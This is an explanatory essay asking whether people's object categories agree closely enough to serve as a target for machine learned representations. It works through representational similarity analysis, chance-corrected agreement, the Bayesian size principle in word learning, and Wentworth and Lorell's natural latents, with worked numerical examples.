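# Whether people's object categories are similar enough to serve as a target for learned representations

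## What the claim says and how agreement between people is measured

People divide what they see into objects and sort the objects into categories, which are sets of things they treat as the same kind, such as cups, dogs or trees. In machine learning, some researchers think people's categories are similar enough for engineers to use as a target. Engineers could train a machine towards those categories, or inspect its internal workings to check whether it has learned them. Whether this would work depends on how far people agree and why, and on whether what they share is definite enough to measure a machine against.

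### Four things two people can agree about

Suppose a mug stands on a table, half full of tea, with a spoon in it. Two people look at it.

Two people looking at a mug of tea and a spoon might differ over where the mug ends. Most people would count the handle as part of the mug and the spoon as a separate object, but it's unclear whether they would count the tea. Psychologists use the term object segmentation for dividing a scene into separate things before deciding what kind of thing each one is. The two people might also differ over the kind. One might count the mug as a cup, while the other reserves that category for small things that come with saucers. The set of things a person counts as falling under a concept is the concept's extension, so these two people have different extensions for "cup".

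People can also use different names for the same category. A British speaker says "lift" where an American says "elevator", though both would point at the same machines. Finally, people can differ on what the mug resembles. One person finds it most like a drinking glass, because people drink from both, and the other finds it most like a bowl, because both are thick and ceramic. A person's similarity structure is the pattern of which things they treat as more or less alike.

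People can agree on one of these four without agreeing on another. In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, Hampton (2024) describes somebody who identifies snakes correctly but believes that snakes are slimy. This person's category has the same extension as a zoologist's, but the person holds a false belief about everything in it. Similarity and extension can differ even within one person's answers. In Hampton's earlier experiments, people rated whales higher as typical fish than as members of the fish category, and did the reverse for seahorses. He suggests that people defer to biologists about membership but go back to overall resemblance when asked about typicality. Hampton also accepts the view of the linguists Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson that people almost certainly have many more concepts than words, which would make names an incomplete guide to concepts.

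Most psychologists use "concept" to mean whatever in a person's mind lets them recognise the members of a category, think about them and draw inferences about them. Philosophers dispute this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main positions: concepts are mental representations, abilities (such as being able to tell cats from other things and to reason about cats), or abstract objects (roughly the meanings of words). It describes the first as the default view in cognitive science. One objection to that view, from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, is that different people can have different mental representations of the same concept. This matters for comparing minds because, if he is right, two people could share the concept of a cup completely while their inner states differed, and finding that difference would not show that they disagreed about cups.

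### The argument in three premises

The case for using people's categories as a target goes like this:

1. People divide and sort the world in similar ways.
2. The causes of that agreement would also act on a machine learner.
3. What people share is definite enough to score a learner against.

So a shared target is feasible. A shared target is anything that human agreement defines precisely enough for engineers to train a learner to match it or score one against it.

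The premise that people agree is four claims, one for each thing people can agree about, and evidence for one doesn't carry over to the others. If everyone in a room calls a mug a mug, that is good evidence about naming but fairly weak evidence about anything else, because a mug is an easy case and people who share a word can apply it to different sets of objects.

The argument extends from people to machines through its premise about why people agree. Suppose people agree about cups because they all have hands of about the same size and all need to drink. Those causes would affect a program that learns from photographs at most indirectly, through the pictures people chose to take. If people instead agree because cups share many properties, so that anyone who knows a thing is a cup can predict a lot about it, then any learner that has to make predictions about kitchens should find the same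 category. Erik, Leon and Lawrence, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long review and critique of one version of this idea, concede that similarities between human minds give only weak evidence about all minds. They add that psychology might be more useful for finding evidence against universal categories. This seems right, because one human culture without a supposedly universal category would be stronger evidence than another hundred cultures with it.

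How much the premise about causes matters depends on how the engineers plan to use the target. If they train a model to reproduce millions of human answers, the model doesn't need to arrive at human categories by itself. But no one can collect answers about every object. The model will have to extend the categories to unlabelled objects, and whether it does so as people would depends on whether similar causes are at work.

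People can agree strongly about typical members of a category but very little about borderline ones. Their categories would then be a definite target only for typical members, suitable for scoring a model on ordinary mugs but not on a soup mug with two handles.

### Who relies on the argument

The boldest version comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, set it out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. His starting point was that people care about trees, cars and other people, and not about the positions of atoms. Anyone who wants a machine to care about the same things must therefore find some way to translate between human concepts and whatever concepts the machine has. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the translation will turn out to be easy, because the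 world itself favours certain concepts and most learners will end up with them. Wentworth split it into three sub-claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

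His examples illustrate the idea of a summary. A metal gear contains an enormous number of vibrating atoms, but an engineer needs only the angle through which it has turned to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. A box of bouncing balls conserves its total energy, its volume and the number of balls, while chaos erases all other information about the balls' earlier positions and speeds. Erik and colleagues add the example of a mouse running from a cat. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse, but the movement of each hair on the cat does not, because noise drowns out the hairs' effects before they reach the mouse. The same would hold for nearly any creature with nearly any goal concerning that cat, so one might expect them all to track the same few facts.

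The sub-claims correspond only roughly to the three premises. Human-compatibility would explain why people agree, because they would all use the same summaries. Convergence is a strong form of the premise that the causes act on machines as well. Abstractability is a claim about physics, and it supplies the cause. Wentworth was optimistic about definiteness, and wrote that if the hypothesis holds, people's concepts "can be precisely and unambiguously specified". He later worked towards such a specification with the natural latent. This is a hidden variable that makes the observed parts of a system independent of one another, and a learner can recover it while ignoring any one part.

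Erik and colleagues point out that definiteness needs an extra assumption. One learner might track a gear's speed of rotation and its temperature separately, while another might track only a weighted mixture of the two. Changing the weights gives an endless family of mixtures, each retaining slightly different information. If learners could settle on any mixture in that family, two of them could hold nearly the same concept, and there would be no fact about which version was the concept. So the hypothesis requires the usable summaries to form a roughly discrete set, with gaps between them.

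Wentworth presented all this as an empirical claim and acknowledged that the tools for testing it did not exist in 2021. He proposed testing abstractability by running a detailed simulation of something realistic and checking whether only a small amount of information travels any distance. The test for human-compatibility was whether a person would recognise that information. For convergence, he proposed training learners in a simulated world whose summaries are already known and looking for those summaries inside the learners. He ultimately hoped for an "abstraction thermometer", a procedure for listing an environment's natural concepts.

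The evidence on convergence that Erik and colleagues collected is mixed. Researchers have found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, and different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal parts. But one early comparison of networks found several features that were peculiar to a single network, and McCoy, Min and Linzen reported in 2019 that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks of the same design on small algebra problems, with the same data in the same order, and the networks still learned different representations. Most of this evidence is about whether networks converge with each other, and they could do so perfectly on something that no person would call a category.

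Other alignment researchers rely on the same conjecture. *Convergence of abstractions*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, argues that if the environment largely determines which concepts a learner forms, a system might come to represent human values accurately, and engineers could then build a simpler mechanism that takes this representation as its goal. The page describes the idea as far from a sufficient plan for safety. Concepts of household objects such as cups are a reasonable first test because they are much easier to share than human values, and if the argument fails for them, it is difficult to see how it would succeed for a value such as fairness.

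A larger and less speculative body of work concerns representational alignment, the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, reviewed this work across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, and sorted it by aim. Some researchers only measure how similar two systems are. Others bring two systems into a common space where they can compare them item by item. A third group changes one system to make it more like the other, and for this group human representations are a target. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* (2025), for instance, reports an attempt to train a vision model towards human brain activity recorded with fMRI.

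Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, argue that human-like representations bring better generalisation, robustness and communication with people, and that a machine cannot learn human values without them. But when they compared 491 trained vision models on learning from a single example, they found a U-shaped relationship with human-likeness. Models very like or very unlike people learned well, and those in between did worst, so making a model slightly more human-like could make it worse at that task. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) also notes that improvements in task performance do not always bring similar improvements in alignment. An engineer who wants human-like categories therefore can't assume that the most capable model will have them.

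### What a learned representation is

A representation is the internal state, in a brain or a trained model, that stands for a thing or a kind of thing. In a model, this state is a list of numbers. An image-recognition network receives a photograph of a mug as a long list of colour and brightness values. It multiplies and adds these values in a series of stages, called layers, each of which produces a new list. The multipliers are more or less random at first. Training adjusts them in small steps so that the network gets better at a task, such as naming the object or filling in a missing patch of the picture. The list the trained network produces for the mug is its learned representation of the mug. If training has gone well, photographs of two different mugs produce lists that are close together, and a photograph of a hammer produces a list that is further away.

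Researchers who design such training methods generally want representations that are useful for a later task. Erik and colleagues remark that these researchers don't usually claim that a different network would learn the same representations.

Two networks are hard to compare directly because the twelfth number in one network's list has no particular connection with the twelfth number in the other's, and the lists may differ in length. Similarly, two people's neurons do not come in matching pairs, and neither do the voxels, the small cubes into which a brain scanner divides the brain. Comparing the inner codes unit by unit would first require working out which unit corresponds to which. *Representational geometry*, a 2013 review by Kriegeskorte and Kievit, notes that this is often difficult and generally requires a separate set of data.

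### Comparing minds by their tables of differences

The way around this problem dates to 1970, when Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman compared the relations among representations rather than the representations themselves. Two people may encode a mug in completely different ways, but we can still test whether both represent it as more similar to a glass than to a hammer.

Representational similarity analysis turns this into a procedure. The researcher presents the same items to two minds or models, records how dissimilar each pair of items is for each of them, and correlates the two tables of dissimilarities. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, list comparisons between individuals, between species, and between brain activity and behaviour among its uses. The dissimilarities can come from many kinds of data. A person can give ratings.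 For a brain or a network, the researcher can correlate the activity patterns for two images and subtract the result from 1, as the CORnet study did for its test set of 50 natural images, which make 1,225 distinct pairs. A language model can be asked in words. In one of the experiments that Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe, the researchers gave GPT models the numerical codes of two colours, asked how similar the colours were on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the answers with people's ratings.

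Suppose two people compare a mug, a glass, a bowl and a hammer. Each person rates how different the two objects are in each of the six possible pairs, with higher numbers for greater difference.

| Pair | Person A | Person B | A's rank | B's rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mug and glass | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| mug and bowl | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| glass and bowl | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
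| bowl and hammer | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| glass and hammer | 8 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| mug and hammer | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Researchers often use a rank correlation because one person's 7 may not mean the same as another's. The formula is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank and n is the number of pairs. With S = 4 and n = 6, this comes to 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. A score of 1 means both people put the pairs in the same order, and 0 means no relation between their orders.

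A and B could disagree about which of these things are cups despite the high correlation of 0.89 between their tables. Suppose each of them counts as a cup anything that differs from the mug by less than 2.5. A would then count the mug and the glass as cups, while B would count the mug and the bowl. They could disagree even if the correlation were perfect, because a table of dissimilarities doesn't include category boundaries. If B's table were identical to A's but B used a cut-off of 3.5, B would count the bowl as a cup and A would not.

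Two people can also agree on which things are cups when their tables are almost uncorrelated. Suppose a third person, C, puts mug and glass at 2, bowl and hammer at 3, mug and hammer at 6, glass and hammer at 7, glass and bowl at 8, and mug and bowl at 9. Perhaps the bowl is steel and C cares mostly about materials. With the cut-off at 2.5, A and C count exactly the same things as cups, but the rank correlation between their tables is 0.03.

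The correlation also depends heavily on which objects are compared. Most of the 0.89 comes from the hammer, which both people placed far from everything else. On the three pairs without the hammer, A and B correlate at only 0.5. Someone who could tell the hammer from the other objects, but could not tell the mug, the glass and the bowl apart, would still score 0.88 against A. A high score on a set of very different objects may therefore show little more than that both parties noticed the large differences.

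### Chance, and people who disagree with themselves

A raw agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would agree by chance. Suppose two people each mark ten of 100 household objects as cups, and they give the same answer on 92 of the 100. If both had marked ten objects at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because most objects would get a "no" from both (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement and divides by the largest possible gain over chance, which gives here (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. That is close to the proportion of cups they have in common, which is six of the ten that each marked.

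The equivalent test for a table of dissimilarities is to shuffle the labels. A's table stays the same, while B's table is relabeled so that the mug becomes the bowl, the bowl becomes the hammer, and so on. Four objects allow 24 arrangements, including the true one. In the example, none of the other 23 reaches 0.89, so a random arrangement would do as well as the true one about 4% of the time. This is limited evidence of real agreement, and four objects couldn't provide much more.

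People also don't fully agree with themselves. Self-consistency is how often one person gives the same answer when asked the same question again, and between-person agreement is how often different people give the same answer to the same question. It makes no sense to expect someone's answers to match another person's better than they match their own. According to Hampton, the borderline items on which people disagree with one another are also the items on which the same person tends to change their mind at a later session, and self-consistency is generally higher than between-person agreement. Because people contradict themselves less often than they contradict each other, wavering can't explain all the disagreement, and part of it must reflect stable differences in what people count as belonging to a category.

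Psychologists use an old formula to estimate how well two sets of answers would correlate without the wavering. Think of each answer as a stable opinion plus some noise. The noise in A's answers has nothing to do with the noise in B's, so it does nothing to make their answers vary together, but it does make each person's answers more spread out. A correlation divides the shared variation by the spread, so noise drags it down. The reliability of a person's answers is the share of their variation that comes from stable opinion, and researchers usually estimate it by correlating the person's answers on two occasions. The correction is then:

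corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If two people's tables correlate at 0.54 and their reliabilities are 0.81 and 0.64, the square root of the product of the reliabilities is 0.72, and dividing 0.54 by 0.72 gives a corrected correlation of 0.75. The agreement is fairly strong, though still well short of 1, and noise made it look moderate. In the mug and hammer example, if A and B each correlated with their own earlier answers at 0.89, the corrected correlation between them would be 1, and there would be no sign of a stable difference.

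The formula assumes that the noise is independent, which can be false. If one photograph of the bowl was badly lit, it may have misled both people in the same way, and their shared error looks like agreement. If people remember and repeat what they said last week, their reliability looks too high and the correction is too small. With small samples, the corrected figure sometimes exceeds 1, which is impossible for a correlation and mainly a sign that the reliabilities were underestimated. When human answers are compared with a model's, the unreliability of the human answers also limits the score that any model could reach. This limit is called the noise ceiling.

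Measuring agreement doesn't help if people's answers depend on the wording of the question. Hampton reports that 54% of people agreed that a lift is a vehicle. When his team asked another group whether a lift is a machine that is also a vehicle, 82% agreed, although anything that is both a machine and a vehicle must be a vehicle. We can calculate agreement precisely for each wording, but it would still be hard to decide which one shows what people really count as a vehicle. A learner that matched one group's answers would score lower against the other's.

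### Matching two structures without the labels

Representational similarity analysis requires the researcher to know which item in one table goes with which item in the other. Unsupervised alignment instead takes two similarity structures without labels and looks for the pairing of items that makes the structures fit best. Muttenthaler and colleagues trace the approach to Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky, who in 2002 presented a method that finds the matching concepts and the overall mapping between two systems at the same time, without any matches given in advance.

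Each of the 24 arrangements from the shuffling test can serve as a guess about which of B's objects is which of A's, with the rank correlation as its score. The correct guess scores highest, at 0.89, so one can match all four objects without knowing their names. Two wrong guesses score 0.83, one that swaps the mug and the glass and one that swaps the glass and the bowl. Any guess that pairs the hammer with a piece of tableware scores at most 0.20.

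This is a harder test than correlating labelled tables, because it can succeed only if each item has a distinctive position among the others and both people put it in roughly the same position. A small change to the example can make it fail. If B had rated mug and glass at 4 and glass and bowl at 3, swapping two neighbouring answers, the ordinary correlation with A would fall to 0.77, which is still fairly high. But all six guesses that keep the hammer in its place would then score exactly 0.77, so the ratings could not distinguish the mug, the glass and the bowl from one another.

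More objects help, because each one then has more relations that identify it, but they also make the search much harder. Ten objects allow over 3.6 million pairings and twenty allow more than two billion billion, so practical methods have to search selectively and may return a good pairing rather than the best one. Whether everyday concepts have distinctive enough positions is an empirical question, and Muttenthaler and colleagues cite encouraging work on it. Brett Roads and Bradley Love found in 2020 that natural environments support the alignment of everyday concepts, and a later study suggests that children's early concepts benefit from the same regularities.

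Even a perfect match between two people's similarity judgements could hide differences between them. Muttenthaler and colleagues trace the question of whether people share representations to John Locke, who wondered whether anyone could find out that two people experience the same colour differently. If one person's colour experiences mirrored another's, with every distance between colours intact, their similarity tables would be identical. Representational similarity analysis would give a correlation of 1, and unsupervised alignment could not distinguish the true pairing from the mirrored one. Object categories are probably less symmetrical than colours, but where two kinds of thing have the same relations to everything else, a researcher needs evidence from outside the similarity structure, such as what people point at when they use the word.

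## The argument from communication and quick word learning

One could argue, without measuring anything, that people must share most of their everyday categories because otherwise they could not talk to each other. John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, and David Lorell build on this idea in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. They start from two observations. The first is that people mostly understand one another. For example, when Carol tells a story in which a fox jumps, her listeners Alice and Bob both come to believe that a fox jumped. The second is that children learn roughly what a new word means from a handful of examples, sometimes just one.

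Quick word learning is stronger evidence than successful communication that people's categories are similar. Two adults who understand each other may have spent years adjusting their usage to match the people around them, but a toddler who hears "cow" once and then points correctly at a different cow has had no time to adjust. The toddler must have been ready to group those two animals together before hearing the word, in much the same way as the adult who said it.

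### Counting the possible meanings

Wentworth and Lorell use a counting argument to show how much a child must rely on prior assumptions to learn a word. Suppose the child sees a one-megabit image (a million binary digits), and a word could mean any rule that assigns yes or no to every possible image. How many examples would the child need to learn the word?

In a small example, each image has four pixels that are either black or white, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible images. A rule for which images a word applies to gives a yes or a no for each of the 16, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules. Each time an adult tells the child whether the word applies to a new image, half of the remaining rules are eliminated, which leaves 8,192 after three examples. For any image the child hasn't seen, exactly half of those rules give a yes and half give a no. The child has therefore learned nothing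 about the other 13 images, and can master the word only by hearing the answer for all 16.

A one-megabit image can take 2^1,000,000 forms, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for which images a word applies to. Picking out one rule takes 2^1,000,000 bits, one for each possible image. That number has about 301,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Since children learn a word from a few examples, they can't be choosing among all these rules, and must have few serious candidates before they hear the word.

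The argument rules out a learner with no expectations about what words mean, but it doesn't establish how many categories people have. Three yes-or-no answers can separate at most eight candidate meanings. But if a child has already sorted animals into a thousand non-overlapping kinds, and assumes that a new word names one of them, a single "this is a cow" picks out one kind in a thousand. The list of candidate meanings could even be immense, as long as the child expects nearly all words to have meanings from a small part of it.

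The candidate meanings must also be similar across people. If an adult used "dog" for a category the child would never consider, the child might still settle on a meaning quickly, but it would be the wrong one. A shared target requires this similarity, and the argument for it is only as strong as the evidence that children's quick guesses are right.

### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a version of this problem in 1960. He imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, one of whom calls out "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist would naturally write down "rabbit", but the word might mean undetached rabbit parts, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life.

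Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, describe a child in the linguist's position. The child hears an adult say "dog" as Max, a Dalmatian, runs by. The word could mean all dogs, all mammals, all spotted things or just Max. It could also mean all dogs except Labradors, all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse, the front half of a dog, or dogs first seen before next Monday and cats first seen later.

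More examples would eliminate some of these meanings. Hearing someone call a Labrador a dog eliminates "all dogs except Labradors". But pointing at more dogs can't eliminate "undetached dog parts", because wherever there is a dog there are undetached dog parts. The counting argument covers only rivals that examples could eliminate. It treats "contains a dog" and "contains undetached dog parts" as one rule, because they give the same answer for every picture. A child who somehow learned the odd meaning would label pictures exactly as everyone else does. This hardly matters to an engineer who wants pictures labelled correctly, but it matters to anyone who wants to infer from correct labels that two people have the same concept.

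### Why three Dalmatians suggest "Dalmatian"

Psychologists have identified several biases that narrow the possible meanings of a new word. Children tend to assume that a new noun names a whole object, which rules out "the front half of the dog". They also tend to assume that it names a kind of thing. *How children generalize novel nouns* describes the usual test, in which an experimenter shows a child a bracelet, calls it a "buxi", and asks which of several other objects is also a buxi. The choices include a necklace, which is the same kind of thing as the bracelet, and a tyre, which is only the same shape.

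These biases still leave "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" as possible meanings of the word used for Max, because all three are kinds of whole object. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that people become more inclined to think the word means "Dalmatian" after hearing it used for three more Dalmatians, even though these examples eliminate no meanings that Max had not already eliminated. This is a difficulty for one old proposal, that learners work out a word's meaning by eliminating candidates that don't fit the examples.

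Xu and Tenenbaum's explanation is that three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant "dog". They model the learner with Bayes' rule. Each candidate meaning has a prior probability, which is how plausible the learner finds it before seeing any examples. The learner multiplies this by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing these examples if the candidate were correct, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the examples are a random sample of the things the word covers, the likelihood of n examples is (1/size)^n, where size is the number of those things. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

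Suppose a learner's world has 1,000 animals, of which 100 are dogs and 10 are Dalmatians. The learner hears the new word "fep" and expects it to name a middle-sized category such as "dog".

| Meaning of "fep" | Size | Before any example | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians | After a Dalmatian, a Labrador and a poodle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 10 | 5% | 38% | 98.4% | 0% |
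| dog | 100 | 80% | 61% | 1.6% | 99.98% |
| animal | 1,000 | 15% | 1% | under 0.001% | 0.02% |

When a learner sees one Dalmatian called a "fep", the best guess is still that "fep" means "dog". But if it did, only one random fep in ten would be a Dalmatian, and three in a row would happen once in a thousand times. If "fep" meant "Dalmatian", three in a row would be certain. That difference is large enough to outweigh the learner's strong initial preference for "dog". Seeing a mix of dogs called feps instead makes the learner almost sure that the word means "dog".

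The size principle can't solve the child's problem alone. If a learner found every possible set of objects equally plausible, the best hypothesis would always be the smallest set that fits, which is the set of examples already seen. The learner would conclude that "fep" means only these three Dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum's reasoning therefore differs from the counting argument but leads to the same conclusion, that a learner can generalise only if most of the prior probability is on relatively few hypotheses.

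They took those hypotheses from people's ratings of how similar various objects were. A standard clustering method turned the ratings into a tree of nested categories, and each cluster became a candidate meaning. This was a sensible way to test the theory, but the model doesn't explain where the candidates come from. It shows that a learner that judges similarity roughly as people do could learn human words from a few examples. A learner that found Dalmatians more similar to dice than to Labradors would apply the same mathematics and infer different word meanings.

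The coincidence effect seems reliable. In the experiments, participants played a game with a puppet that spoke an alien language. They saw one or more photographs with a made-up label, then picked out everything else they thought the label applied to from a grid of 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. Adults and children aged three to four both generalised more narrowly after several similar examples than after one. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed twelve later experiments of this kind and found the effect in the first block of trials but not in the second, probably because participants had by then worked out what the game was about.

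Caplan also found that people generalised more broadly when they saw the examples one at a time than when they saw the same examples side by side. The Bayesian account doesn't predict this, because a delay of a second or two shouldn't affect a learner who is only weighing hypotheses against the evidence. He proposes that learners who hear a new word build its meaning from the features they notice in the object, which are more often the ones that stand out, rather than choosing among ready-made meanings. Seeing three Dalmatians together makes their common features more noticeable, so the meaning is more likely to include spots.

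Wentworth and Lorell infer from quick word learning that the child has almost finished narrowing down the possible meanings before hearing the word. If Caplan is right, this part of the argument needs rewording, because hearing a word partly prompts the child to form a category, and the child may form it on the spot. The counting argument still applies, because a learner that could build any meaning would have as much trouble as one that could choose any. But people might then share a prior tendency to notice the same features, and two people with that tendency could still form somewhat different categories.

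### How much children learn from a few examples

There is good evidence that children often guess a new word's meaning correctly. Xu and Tenenbaum describe a 1978 experiment by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett, in which an adult pointed to two trays, one blue and one olive green, and asked a child for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many of the children worked out from one or two requests that "chromium" meant olive green, and about half remembered the connection roughly five weeks later. In another study, three-year-olds who learned a new word for a German shepherd preferred to apply it to a poodle rather than a bone.

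Younger children do less well. *The Limits of Infants' Early Word Learning* reports four experiments with 10-month-olds, who could learn new names for two objects after very little exposure. But they mostly failed to extend the names to other members of the same category, even after seeing several examples. They showed only weak success, and only when the two objects looked very different and belonged to very different kinds. Either the candidate categories are not all in place at ten months, or infants that young don't yet expect words to name them.

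The examples in these experiments are also unusually clear. Schoener, Johnson and Suanda (2025), in *Learning Partial Word Meanings From Referentially Ambiguous Naming Events*, describe an earlier study in which adults watched silent videos of parents talking to children and had to guess the word a parent said when a beep sounded. Even for common nouns, only 17% guessed correctly. In their own experiment, they gave 60 adults nine pages from children's picture books for each of eight made-up words, with the text removed. The participants named the right English noun 56% of the time. When they named the wrong one, they still correctly chose which of two new pages the word belonged to 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

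These adults failed because they didn't know which thing in the scene the speaker meant. They can't have failed for lack of the right category, since they already had the concept of a ball or an apple. The counting argument starts after this problem is solved, when the child knows which animal the word applies to. The low scores therefore don't refute the argument, but they do mean that "a handful of examples" should be read as a handful of clear examples. These may be scattered among many others that teach the child only a loose association, such as one between apples and kitchens.

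### Natural latents

The counting argument implies that the candidates are few and similar across people, but it does not identify them. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the candidates are natural latents. A latent is a variable that a learner cannot observe but uses to explain what it does observe. For example, people watching many rolls of a loaded die cannot see its bias, but they can explain the rolls by supposing that the die has one.

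Two learners could explain the same observations in different ways. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, also credit this problem to Quine, citing his 1975 paper on rival theories that make all the same predictions. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent can be translated into Bob's terms, if she knows only that he predicts the same things she does and has some complete explanation of them.

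Alice and Bob observe a system with at least two parts, and they agree on how to divide it into those parts. They also assign the same probability to every combination of observations. Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the latent, one part tells you nothing more about the other. If you know the bias of the die, the first 500 rolls don't help you predict the next 500.
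- Redundancy: you can work out the latent from either part alone. A small patch from a photograph of a bicycle may be enough to tell you the bicycle's colour, and so may a patch from elsewhere in the picture.

The temperature of a gas in a closed box very nearly meets both conditions. You can work it out from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you can infer almost nothing about the movements of molecules in one chunk from those in a distant one.

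Suppose that Alice's latent meets both conditions and that Bob's meets only mediation. By redundancy, both parts of the system contain the information in Alice's latent, so it is something the parts have in common. By mediation, Bob's latent accounts for everything the parts have in common, since they have no further connection once he knows its value. Bob's latent must therefore contain the information in Alice's, which makes hers a function of his, so anyone who knew the value of his could calculate the value of hers. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, and they are the same variable in two different codes.

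Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if hers is natural. Bob could use a complete copy of the first part as his latent. This satisfies mediation trivially, because once he knows the first part, seeing it again tells him nothing more about the second. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in this case, she must be able to work hers out from the first part alone. Bob could equally have copied the second part, so she must be able to work it out from that alone too, which is the redundancy condition.

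Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem allows for errors, measured in bits of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a known fact has zero. In an example from the 2025 paper, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority. On average, seeing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, so the majority is almost redundant. The bias mediates between the batches. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. This makes sense because the bias leaves room for doubt only when the coin is close to fair.

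If word meanings were natural latents, that would explain both everyday observations. Alice and Bob could understand each other because each could translate the other's meanings. Children could learn words quickly because they would already have found the latents by looking at the world, and would only need to hear which word goes with which latent. The theorem would also give a reason not to worry much about whether "gavagai" means rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, since the two carry the same information, though it would not settle which is meant.

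### Testing the guarantee on flowers

To test the conditions on real data, Wentworth and Lorell used a well-known dataset of the sepal and petal lengths and widths of about 150 irises. They ran an ordinary clustering program on it twice, starting from different random guesses, and called the first run Alice and the second Bob. They wanted to know whether Alice's cluster label for a flower was nearly a function of Bob's.

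With no other information about a flower, its label is uncertain by 1.570 bits in Alice's run and 1.571 in Bob's, about what three groups of nearly equal size would give. Knowing Bob's label for the flower leaves 0.222 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, and knowing Alice's leaves the same amount about Bob's. Each run's label therefore removes about 86% of the uncertainty about the other's.

The theorem gives upper limits to compare with this figure. With four measurements, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that the label can be recovered when any single measurement is ignored. They added up the information lost by dropping each measurement in turn, which came to 0.168 bits for Alice and 0.246 for Bob. Dropping petal width lost the most information in both runs. To each total they added 0.099 bits for each run, because neither run's labels were completely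 certain even given all four measurements. The resulting limits are 0.366 bits for the uncertainty about Alice's label given Bob's and 0.444 bits for the reverse. The measured 0.222 bits is within both limits.

The test shows that the calculation works and gives limits of a useful size, but it doesn't tell us about human categories, because it compared the two runs with each other and not with the species that botanists recognise. Alice and Bob were also two runs of the same program on the same data, which makes them much more alike than any two people. The limits hold only if the two runs make the same predictions about new flowers, and their predictions differed slightly. Wentworth and Lorell don't know how to allow for the difference, and report that the first approach they tried failed. The error for mediation was exactly zero, but only because the clustering program assumes that the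 measurements are independent within each cluster. In real irises of one species, flowers with long petals tend to have wide petals too.

### What the theorem assumes

Equal predictions are a demanding requirement for people. A gardener and a city child, for example, expect different things of an iris. The theorem only needs them to agree about the parts in question, but it's unclear how often two people agree exactly even about those.

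The agreed division into parts is just as important. A single roll of a die gives very little information about its bias, so the bias is not redundant across single rolls, though it nearly is across two batches of 500. For the irises, the experimenters gave both runs the same four measurements. People have to pick their own features, and if Alice attends to shape while Bob attends to material, the theorem doesn't apply to them until someone shows that their features are translatable too. Wentworth's answer is to assume that all learners agree at a lower level, about which events are close together in space and time. That is plausible for people, but Wentworth and Lorell admit to big gaps between this starting point and a category such as "teacup". The shape of one particular teacup may well be a natural latent, because it stays the same over time and you can recover it from a look at any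 one moment. But the word "teacup" covers many shapes, and they have not worked out which features of those shapes a learner should use to group them. They also say that cluster labels are not rich enough for most everyday words.

A natural latent also doesn't always exist. In the exact case, one exists only when some quantity can be worked out with certainty from each part and explains all of the connection between the parts. Parents' heights explain part of the connection between two brothers' heights, but they can't be worked out from one brother's height alone. Two learners could explain the brothers' heights with different latents, with no guarantee that either latent could be translated into the other.

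It is still unclear whether any given human category qualifies. "Cup" doesn't seem to fit perfectly. Ceramic cups usually have handles and paper cups usually don't, so even when you know something is a cup, learning its material helps you guess whether it has a handle. This violates mediation. Splitting cups into mugs and paper cups would fix this, but then the natural latent would be the finer division, and the theorem would give no reason to expect people to share the category "cup". Redundancy is also doubtful for borderline objects. You can recognise a typical mug without seeing its handle, but for a wide, shallow vessel the handle may be the only reason you call it a cup rather than a bowl.

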